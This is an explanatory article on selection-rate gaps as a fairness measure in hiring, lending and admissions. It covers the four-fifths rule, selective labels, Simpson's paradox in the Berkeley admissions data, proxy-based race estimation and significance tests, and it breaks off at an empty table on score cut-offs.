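# Selection-rate gaps as a measure of fairness when correct decisions are unknown

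## What a selection-rate gap is and why it is used when correct decisions are unknown

A selection-rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often their members receive a favourable decision, such as a job interview, a loan or release on bail. Regulators, auditors and researchers use it to look for unfairness in hiring, lending, admissions and criminal justice. Calculating it requires only each person's group and the decision they received, so it can be used even when nobody knows which decisions were correct.

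A group's selection rate is the share of its members in the pool who receive the favourable decision. If 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a recruiter or a piece of software picks 180 of the men and 80 of the women for interview, the selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. The selection-rate gap is the difference between those rates, 10 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, which for the women is 20/30, or about 0.67. When the rates are equal, the gap is zero, the ratio is 1, and the decisions satisfy demographic parity. Many authors call the same condition statistical parity, and some call it independence or group fairness.

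All of this describes what the employer did, but not whether it picked the right people. An applicant is qualified if they have the property the decision is meant to reward, here the ability to do the job well, whether or not anyone can observe it. The qualification rate, usually called the base rate in the technical literature, is the share of a group that is qualified. Perhaps 150 of the 400 women could do the job well, a qualification rate of 37.5%, but the employer does not know which women they are. It lacks the ground truth, the fact that would show whether a given decision was right.

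Three letters make these ideas easier to handle. D stands for the decision, with D = 1 for an interview and D = 0 for a rejection. Y stands for being qualified, with Y = 1 for yes and Y = 0 for no. G stands for the group, here m or w. The women's selection rate is then P(D = 1 | G = w), the probability of selection given that the applicant is a woman, and their qualification rate is P(Y = 1 | G = w). The gap in the example is

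P(D = 1 | G = m) − P(D = 1 | G = w) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

Most people who calculate a gap want to know about unequal treatment, which means that equally qualified members of different groups have different chances of selection, whatever the cause. Among qualified applicants, that means P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = m) differs from P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = w). Direct use of group membership is a narrower idea, meaning that the decision would change if only the person's group, or a signal of it such as a first name, were changed. A screen that marks down career breaks may not use sex at all and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men, which is unequal treatment without direct use. Because the formula for the gap leaves out Y, which the definition of unequal treatment includes, the gap is easy to calculate but hard to interpret.

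### How ground truth goes missing

Often an outcome can be observed only for the people selected. The employer will learn how well its new hires work, but not how well the 740 applicants it never interviewed would have worked. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, "label" being the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also discusses. A defendant released on bail may appear for trial, miss it or commit another crime. If the defendant is detained, no one can observe these outcomes, which are what a risk-assessment tool tries to predict. The hiring records used in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé-screening algorithms, have the same problem. They include demographic data on every applicant, but hiring and offer outcomes only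 for those who had an interview.

Nobody repays or defaults on a loan that the bank refused, so there may be no outcome to discover for rejected applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) allows that the label may exist for everyone but be hidden for the rejected, or may come into existence only when an applicant is accepted. The definition above relies on the first reading because it refers to qualified people among the rejected.

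Other outcomes arrive too late. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank that screens mortgage applications by predicting who will repay in due time, for example within ten years. If the bank waited ten years to check those predictions, it would probably have retired the model by then, and the applicants it checked would have come from a different housing market.

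Records can also be plentiful but wrong, because the people who made them were biased. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, separate a true observed outcome, such as the result of a reliable blood test, from an outcome that a person decided. Their example of a human decision is admissions at St George's Hospital Medical School, where a system was trained on records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with grammar and spelling mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often, and the system came to link race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. By their account, the bias persisted after non-native applicants' English had improved. Such a system would agree closely with the old decisions if it were tested against them. Arrest records raise a similar worry in criminal justice. *Ground(less)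 Truth* (2023) notes that re-arrest is commonly used as a substitute for reoffending. A re-arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the person did.

The last difficulty is disagreement about what counts as merit. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that whether ground truth is available depends on how the outcome is defined. If a college defines the outcome as "admitted", its records contain only past opinions of applicants. If it chooses "graduated with high grades", it can observe the outcome after some years. But a college might also want students who will become good doctors in places short of them, and grades don't identify those students. Makhlouf and colleagues also describe a US health-care system that predicted patients' future spending and used the predictions to help decide who got extra help. Black patients had been spending less on health services than white patients,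 so they were sicker than white patients with the same predicted score. The system might have predicted spending well, but it missed people who were ill and needed the help.

A lender waiting for repayments at least knows that it is missing data. But an employer with twenty years of performance reviews, or a college with twenty years of admission decisions, can easily mistake those records for ground truth.

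### Why other fairness measures need Y

Most alternatives to the gap compare how well decisions match qualifications in each group. The figures that Bargh and colleagues made up for their bank show what is needed to compute each one. The bank has 6,000 applicants from an experienced workforce, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 from a young workforce, of whom 200 do. It preselects 1,800 experienced applicants, including 600 who repay, and 600 young ones, including 60 who repay.

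| Measure | Share compared between groups | Whose Y it needs | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | All applicants who are selected | Nobody's | 30% | 30% |
| Equal error rates | Qualified applicants who are rejected | Everyone's | 70% | 70% |
| Equal error rates | Unqualified applicants who are selected | Everyone's | 30% | 30% |
| Calibration | Selected applicants who are qualified | That of the selected | 33% | 10% |
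| Accuracy by group | Applicants whose decision was right | Everyone's | 57% | 66% |

Equalized odds means that both error rates are the same in each group. Equal opportunity is the weaker condition that qualified people have the same chance of selection in each group. Full calibration applies to scores and requires that, among people with the same score, the same share be qualified in each group. Checking this across the whole range of scores takes outcomes for rejected people too. Some of the bank's rows are equal across groups and others are not because its selection is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues show that when qualification rates differ, as 33% and 10% do, only random selection can equalise the selection rates and both error rates together.

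On the day of the decision, a real bank could fill in only the first row. It would know that it had selected 1,800 of 6,000 applicants from one group and 600 of 2,000 from the other. The selection rate counts good and bad choices together, so the bank can calculate it without telling them apart. Every other row requires the bank to distinguish good choices from bad ones, and it may never learn the outcomes for the 5,600 applicants it passed over.

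Label-based measures are unreliable when computed only on the selected people. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that zero disparity among the accepted does not guarantee zero disparity in the whole population. For equal opportunity, which compares the acceptance rates of qualified people across groups, the calculation is uninformative. Everyone in the data was accepted, so the rate is 100% in each group and the difference is always zero, however the decision-maker behaved.

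The other shortcut is to predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as data. A group's estimated qualification rate is then off by its rejection rate times the average prediction error among its rejected members. In the résumé example, the employer rejects 80% of the women, so a model that overrates rejected women by 5 points inflates the women's estimated qualification rate by 4 points. Checking that error requires either the missing outcomes or assumptions about how closely accepted people resemble rejected ones. Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study because anyone can estimate it directly, without the missing outcomes.

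Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe the same asymmetry for courts in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Once a firm is using a screening model, a court cannot reliably measure the model's accuracy on the people who applied, because their outcomes arrive late or exist only for those selected. But the court can measure the disparity in selection rates from the model's decisions and the applicants' groups.

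### From employment law to computer science

Selection-rate comparisons became important in US employment law after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination by employers but left unclear whether they could keep using aptitude tests, as many did. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company's requirement that workers have a high-school diploma and pass standardised tests. It held that such requirements could be illegal, even without any intent to discriminate, if they disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the job. The rates at which different groups met a requirement could therefore be used as evidence of its effect on them.

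Federal agencies then issued conflicting guidance on tests, and in 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Their best-known provision is the four-fifths rule, under which the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). In the résumé example, the women's ratio of 0.67 is below four-fifths. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

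The Guidelines counted a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer validated it, for instance with data showing that test scores predicted job performance. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a procedure without adverse impact needed no such study. Employers therefore had to collect evidence about Y only when the gap amounted to adverse impact. According to the federal government's personnel office, OPM, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them.

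Computer scientists took up the comparison when they began looking for numerical definitions of fair prediction. Dwork and colleagues discussed statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), but they thought it inadequate by itself and argued instead that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths threshold into a formal property testable in data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) observes that the impact ratio has since become a general convention in fairness research, well outside employment. The maintainers of Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness in machine learning, object to that spread. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* includes functions for both the difference and the ratio, but warns that the four-fifths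 threshold is not valid outside US federal employment law.

### A signal to investigate or a definition of unfairness

Enforcement agencies compared selection rates after the fact to decide which employers should explain themselves. In computer science, Raghavan and Kim write, developers use selection rates in advance as a target. They instruct a learning algorithm to find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least four-fifths, rather than simply the most accurate model for the data. No one asks afterwards why the rates differed, because the algorithm has already removed most of the difference.

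A selection-rate gap can be used as a signal of possible unfairness or as the definition of unfairness. People who use it as a signal investigate what caused the gap, and may find that the decision-maker acted fairly. People who use it as a definition consider the gap itself unfair and try to close it. The difference would become clear if Y were known for every applicant. Those who had treated the employer's 10-point gap as a signal would stop using it and compare the selection rates of qualified men and qualified women instead. Those who had treated it as a definition would keep using it, because their definition doesn't depend on applicants' qualifications.

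The second position needs its own defence. Fairlearn's documentation says that demographic parity rests on one of two assumptions: that the data misrepresent the world, as when an employer's bias has kept capable women out of its records, or that the data are accurate and the world is unjust. Either may be true in a given case, and some people hold that equal rates are a moral requirement in themselves. But the absence of ground truth supports neither assumption. Auditors use the selection rate because they don't know the correct decisions, and that leaves open whether the employer's 10-point gap comes from the applicants' qualifications, the screen, or both.

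## Choosing the decision, the applicant pool and the groups

Every selection rate has a denominator, such as the 400 women who applied in the interview example. Anyone calculating selection rates must first decide which decision counts as favourable, which jobs to include, who counts as an applicant and which groups to compare. Changing these choices can create, remove or reverse a gap, even if the employer treats everyone as before.

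### The stage of the process

Hiring usually takes several steps, each with its own selection rates. Suppose the employer in the example draws up its interview list in two steps. Software first passes 360 of the 600 men (60%) and 200 of the 400 women (50%), an impact ratio of 0.83. A recruiter then picks 180 of the remaining men (50%) and 80 of the remaining women (40%), a ratio of 0.80. Neither ratio is below four-fifths, but the ratios multiply, so the women's ratio over both steps is 0.67. An auditor would therefore miss the gap by testing each step only on its own.

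The software's screening step is the right one to measure if the question is about the software, but a question about the employer requires measuring the whole process. The recruiter's step is hard to interpret alone because its pool includes only people who passed the software's screening. If the software rejected many capable women, the women who reached the recruiter may be stronger on average than the men, so equal selection rates at the recruiter's step would not mean equal treatment.

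Many screening tools produce scores, so someone must also decide which scores count as selection. Raghavan and Kim point out that when two groups' scores are distributed differently, the comparison between their selection rates changes with the cut-off. Some employers use no cut-off and instead rank the applicants and interview down the list until they make an offer. A selection rate based on an assumed cut-off may then not match any decision the employer made.

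### The job or office

The largest study of a hiring algorithm in use shows how much can depend on whether an auditor combines jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted applicants as selected if they scored above 0.5, which pymetrics labels "recommend". Employers typically reject the other applicants, although some divide the scores into three or five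 bands. The researchers did not know whom the employers hired.

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They recorded adverse impact when a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, with a z-statistic of at least 1.96.

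Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It raises the standard of evidence for each position so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. With the correction, the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 136 to 82.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
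|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If all applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Even combining positions by type of occupation hid the gaps everywhere except in architecture and engineering, where the selection-rate ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

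Earlier analyses by pymetrics had found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the earlier work averaged across positions and covered far fewer of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, illustrates the effect of averaging with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In the table, however, adverse impact against White applicants was very rare, so the average probably hid the gaps in the 82 positions mainly because most other positions had smaller gaps, rather than because opposite gaps cancelled out.

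The study did not measure whether the scores predict job performance and had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so it cannot show what caused the gaps. Black applicants to the 82 positions may have been less likely to have traits those jobs needed, or the games may have picked up differences unrelated to the work. Bana guesses that some gameplay acts as a proxy for race and says the employees used to train the models were probably not very diverse. She also says the paper contains no causal evidence. The Stanford HAI summary says the system "discriminated" in these positions, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

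Separating decisions by office can also make a gap disappear. In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the records in 1975 and found few departments where women's admissions differed significantly from what equal rates would predict. Those departments favoured women about as often as men. After allowing for department, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

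The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments that show where the pooled gap came from. Together these departments admitted 45% of men and 30% of women. Two of them admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and about half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to those two. The most selective department admitted 6% of men and 7% of women. In Simpson's paradox, a difference between groups disappears or reverses once the data are divided into parts.

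The interview example can produce the same reversal. Suppose the employer was filling two jobs.

| Job | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Analyst | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 320 (12.5%) |
| Both jobs | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Women have the higher selection rate in each job and the lower rate overall. A group's pooled rate is an average of its rates in the separate jobs, weighted by where its members applied:

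Men: (400/600 × 40%) + (200/600 × 10%) = 30%

Women: (80/400 × 50%) + (320/400 × 12.5%) = 20%

If women had been selected at the men's rate in each job, their pooled rate would have been 80/400 × 40% + 320/400 × 10%, or 16%. That is 14 points below the men's 30%, entirely because a larger share of women than men applied for the analyst job. Within the jobs, women were selected at higher rates than men, which raises their pooled rate from 16% to 20% and reduces the gap to 10 points.

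Another method is to compare the groups as if they had applied to the same mix of departments. The University of Pennsylvania calculation does this by weighting each of the six Berkeley departments by its total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the pooled gap apparently came from screening earlier in people's education. A department's own applicants are the right pool for judging its committee, since the committee could not admit people who had applied elsewhere. But the university decides how many places each department has, and women had applied mostly to departments with few places per applicant. If staff in the less selective departments had discouraged women from applying, or if the university had expanded the departments that men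 preferred, the differences between departments would be part of the unfairness, and dividing the data by department would hide it.

One department admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants. The committee may have favoured women, or the few women who applied may have been unusually strong. Similar rates within a department would not prove that its committee was fair, either.

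The choice between pooled and separate rates depends partly on who put people into the categories. Berkeley's applicants chose their departments, though perhaps under pressure. If an employer took general applications and assigned most of the women to the analyst job, the assignment would be one of the employer's own decisions. The pooled rate would include the effect of that decision, but separate rates for each job would leave it out.

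### Who counts as an applicant

Even for a single job, the pool depends on who applied and whom the employer counts. In the Griggs case, the power company required a high-school diploma. If an auditor had counted only people with diplomas as applicants, the figures would not have shown the effect of that requirement on Black workers. An auditor who limits the pool to people who meet the stated requirements can examine how the employer chose among them, but not the effect of the requirements themselves.

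The 1978 Guidelines allow for discouraged applicants and special recruiting. As Raghavan and Kim explain, an employer that discourages women or minority candidates from applying changes its pool before screening starts, so the selection rates may not measure the employer's overall effect. Suppose the employer's reputation deters 200 of the 400 women in the original example from applying, and it would have rejected all of them. It still interviews 80 women, but their selection rate rises from 20% (80/400) to 40% (80/200), which is higher than the men's 30%.

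Suppose the employer instead recruits at women's colleges and attracts 200 extra female applicants, of whom it interviews 20. It now interviews 100 women rather than 80, but their selection rate falls from 20% to 16.7% and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 13.3. An employer judged only by its gap would have a reason to stop recruiting at these colleges. An auditor can look for such changes in the applicant pool by comparing the number and qualifications of applicants before and after a recruitment campaign, and by comparing the pool with people in the area who do similar work.

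Some tools have no applicants. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches a platform's profiles and shows a recruiter the ten best matches for a job. Suppose it returns seven men and three women. If the pool is everyone on the platform, half of them women, the women's impact ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. If the pool is only those who work in the industry, 70% of them men, the ratio is 1. The result depends on the pool, and the firm choosing the pool may be the same one that wants to pass the test.

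Testing a tool before it is in use raises the same problem, because there are no real applicants yet. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (2020), Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined pymetrics' source code under a grant that the company paid for. They confirmed that the company checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release. But the check used a held-out set of people whose race and sex were known, rather than the people who would later apply. A model could pass it and still show adverse impact among real applicants, as some did in the later study. The company says it rechecks models after release because the applicant pool can strongly affect who gets through (pymetrics, 2023).

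Counting people can also give a different result from counting applications, because some people apply more than once. About 16% of the people in the pymetrics data did so. Bommasani and colleagues report that 25.9% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, and that 30.7% of Black applicants sent at least one application to such a position. The Stanford HAI summary rounds the 25.9% to 26% and describes it as a share of applicants, not applications.

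### Which groups to compare

A comparison of men with women can miss a gap that affects only some women. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 40 White men, 20 White women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 30% for men, for women, for White applicants and for Black applicants. Comparing all four groups shows that White women and Black men are selected at half the rate of White men and Black women.

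Comparing selection rates only by sex would mostly hide the gaps by race in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against women in 1.75% of the positions they could test, and against men in 0.1%. When they split each racial group by sex, they found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of positions and against Black men in 9.7%.

Using finer groups makes the results harder to compare. If the data cover the same people, splitting groups can raise the highest selection rate, which is the benchmark for every impact ratio, but cannot lower it. Ratios can therefore fall even though no one's decision has changed. With smaller groups, fewer positions also have enough applicants to test, and chance affects each rate more.

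The demographic categories may not suit the applicant pool. pymetrics used US racial categories, but its applicants came from many countries, and the most common city in the data was London. Applicants who find no suitable category may choose "Other" or leave the question blank.

### When group data are missing

The pymetrics records lack race for 59.8% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and applicants could decline to answer. When an employer forbids the question, whole positions drop out of the analysis, but the rates for other positions are unaffected. When individual applicants decline, the rates within a position will be wrong if those who answer have different chances of selection from those who do not. Wilson and colleagues report that, according to pymetrics, more than 75% of players completed its optional survey, which suggests that employers' choices may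 account for much of the missing data.

Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the total number of people and positions affected, but the ratio in a particular position could still be too high or too low.

Group data are often missing. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, say the reasons include legal prohibitions, privacy standards and companies' fear of bad publicity. They prefer people's own answers to labels assigned by others. But US credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to require applicants to state their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census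 figures to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Regulators used it to support a $98 million fine against a large car lender, and critics argued that the method exaggerated the disparity.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show how that can happen in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. In their example, 70 of 100 people in a rich neighbourhood belong to group A and 30 to group B. In a poor neighbourhood the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true selection rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely group will label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The estimated rates are then 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points.

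The auditor can avoid this error by using the probabilities as weights. Each person in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and the estimated gap is the correct 40 points. But the weighted estimate is correct only if, on average, group membership and approval are unrelated among people with the same surname or address information.

Suppose instead that the lender approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one. The true gap is 30 points. Assigning people to their most likely group gives 54 points, and weighting gives about 22. Weighting therefore understates the gap when a lender favours group A over group B within the same neighbourhood, a pattern an auditor would particularly want to detect. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups generally overstated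 the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the probability required for assignment, while weighting tended to understate it.

A proxy that guesses each person's group more accurately does not necessarily give a better estimate of the disparity. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the two are only weakly related. The quality of the estimate depends mainly on whether the proxy's mistakes are related to the decisions. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot identify the true disparity, however many people are in the data.

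Fabris and colleagues estimate how many members of each group are among the selected and the rejected, without labelling individuals. In the interview example, if women are estimated to make up 30.8% of the 260 people selected and 43.2% of the 740 rejected, then about 80 women were selected and 320 rejected, a selection rate of 20%. In five sets of experiments, this method estimated selection-rate gaps better than earlier approaches. It still needs a separate set of people whose groups are known, and the estimate can be wrong if characteristics relate to group membership differently in that set than among the real applicants.

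## Calculating the gap: difference, ratio and statistical significance

Once an auditor has settled the decision, the pool and the groups, the calculation needs four counts: how many people in each group applied and how many the employer selected. Let s_m and s_w be the selection rates of men and women, and n_m and n_w the numbers who applied. If men have the higher rate, then

selection-rate gap = s_m − s_w

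impact ratio = s_w / s_m

Neither figure shows how many people it rests on. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which measures how easily chance could produce a gap of the size they found. The usual choice is the pooled two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues used on each position in their hiring data. It starts from the null hypothesis that men and women have the same underlying chance of selection, and estimates that chance by putting everyone together:

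p = (s_m n_m + s_w n_w) / (n_m + n_w)

z = (s_m − s_w) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_m + 1/n_w)]

The denominator of the second formula is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. If the null hypothesis is true, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, and by convention a result outside that range is statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

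For the employer that interviewed 180 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women, the pooled rate is 26% and the standard error is 2.8 points. The 10-point gap gives a z of 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.0004.

### The same rates with different numbers of people

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 10 applicants of each sex and the other with 100. The table adds a third firm with 1,000 applicants of each sex and a fourth with far more applicants and much closer rates.

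| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.2 | under 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 90% and 88% | 0.98 | 4.5 | under 0.00001 |

The first three firms all fail the four-fifths rule by the same margin, but the smallest hired only three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men instead. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the 1978 Guidelines allow agencies to consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure used elsewhere (EEOC). Combining years makes the groups larger, but if the mix of jobs changed in the meantime, the combined rates can mislead, as Berkeley's did.

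The z-test is unreliable for the smallest firm because it is an approximation that works only when each group has a reasonable number of people selected and rejected. A common rule of thumb is to switch to Fisher's exact test if the null hypothesis predicts fewer than five people in any of these four categories. Here it predicts 2.5 hires in each group.

Fisher's test counts the possible outcomes instead of using an approximation. Suppose the firm had filled its five places by drawing at random from ten men and ten women. There are 15,504 possible sets of five, and all of them are at least as uneven as three to two, so the p-value for a three-to-two split is 1. The p-value is 0.30 for four to one and 0.03 for five to zero, the only split that falls below 0.05. The z-test exaggerates the evidence in both cases, giving 0.12 for four to one and 0.01 for five to zero.

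The firm with 100 applicants of each sex has a z of 1.6, which is not significant, but this doesn't show that its underlying rates are equal. If those rates are 30% and 20%, a test on 100 people per group will miss the difference about 63% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, an auditor would need about 290 people per group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for calculating sample sizes before collecting data, and advises treating the answers as rough approximations.

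Some groups are so small that even a selection rate of zero is not statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, rejecting every member of a group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members. At a 10% selection rate, the probability that nobody is selected by chance is about 12% for a group of 20 and 2.5% for a group of 35.

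With very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. The fourth firm selects 90% of one group and 88% of the other, a difference few people would notice in practice, yet its z is nearly as high as that of the firm with a 10-point gap. Raghavan and Kim point out that a significant result may reflect sample size as much as the employer's behaviour.

The four-fifths rule and significance tests often lead to opposite conclusions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (Eissenstat, 2016) argues that this lets judges choose whichever test suits their view of a case. In its main example, Jones v. City of Boston, Black and White police officers' results on a hair test for drugs differed by about one percentage point, and a federal appeals court accepted that difference as enough for an initial case. Eissenstat wants courts to require practical significance as well,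 meaning a gap large enough to matter. That would deal with trivial gaps in large samples, but someone would still have to decide how large the gap must be and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio.

### When the difference and the ratio disagree

Raghavan and Kim give two cases in which that choice matters. A highly selective employer hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. A less selective one hires 90% and 73%.

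| | Selective employer | Less selective employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 2% and 1.5% | 90% and 73% |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.5 points | 17 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 (fails) | 0.81 (passes) |
| Rejection rates | 98% and 98.5% | 10% and 27% |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.005 | 2.7 |
| z with 1,000 applicants per group | 0.9 | 9.8 |

The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to one-fifth of the highest selection rate, which is 18 percentage points when that rate is 90% and 0.4 points when it is 2%. The selective employer fails the rule, although equal rates would have given only 5 more jobs to every 1,000 Black applicants. The less selective employer passes, although equal rates would have given them 170 more jobs per 1,000 applicants and it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as White applicants.

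A ratio of rejection rates would reverse the two verdicts and probably also change how the Boston case looks. If 99% of one group and 98% of another pass a drug test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.99, but the second group fails twice as often. The ratio of failure rates is informative here because nearly everyone passes and failing is what changes someone's life, but for a job that few applicants get, the ratio of selection rates is more useful to an applicant. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting each group's selection rate, since a reader can calculate any of the other measures from those.

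Researchers sometimes confuse the difference in selection rates with the ratio. Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. The employer in the interview example would meet that limit with its 10-point gap, but its impact ratio of 0.67 fails the actual rule.

The amount of data needed also depends on the selection rates. Chance variation is greatest when an employer selects about half of its applicants, so a 5-point gap is harder to detect near that rate. By the z-test formula, a gap between 50% and 55% becomes significant at about 770 people per group, while a gap between 0.1% and 5.1% becomes significant with far fewer.

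### What a confidence interval adds

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. For large groups, the 95% interval is

(s_m − s_w) ± 1.96 × √[s_m(1 − s_m)/n_m + s_w(1 − s_w)/n_w]

If an auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying gap. For the employer with 600 men and 400 women, the interval runs from 4.6 to 15.4 points. For the firm with 100 applicants of each sex, it runs from −2 to 22 points, which includes both zero and a very large gap. Reporting that result only as "not significant" would hide the possibility of a large gap. For the firm with rates of 90% and 88%, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9 points, so the gap is very probably real and small.

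*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a large-sample confidence interval for the impact ratio. For the employer in the interview example, that interval is 0.51 to 0.82. The employer's gap is clearly different from zero, but the data do not quite rule out an underlying ratio above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues required both a low observed ratio and a significant z-test, but this does not test whether the underlying ratio is below 0.8, because the z-test only compares the gap with zero.

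Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian interval for small groups, when either group has fewer than 30 people selected or fewer than 30 rejected. They start by treating all possible selection rates as equally plausible, update that assumption with the counts, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

Ferrara and colleagues compared these intervals with a fixed limit of 10 points on two standard datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of incomes from the US census, retraining a model on 20 random divisions of each. For one small group of defendants, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the divisions, but the interval included zero every time. For one large group in the income data, the gap stayed within 10 points but the interval excluded zero. They count that as a violation of demographic parity, and under their definition the firm with rates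 of 90% and 88% would also violate it. The interval is more useful if the auditor reads its whole range rather than just checking whether it includes zero.

An interval can also show which verdicts could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models while changing only numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit, 6 changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and some verdicts share records, so the proportions may differ in other audits.

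### Scores and cut-offs

When a system produces scores, changing the cut-off can move the difference and the ratio in opposite directions. Suppose men's scores average 50 and women's average 45, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
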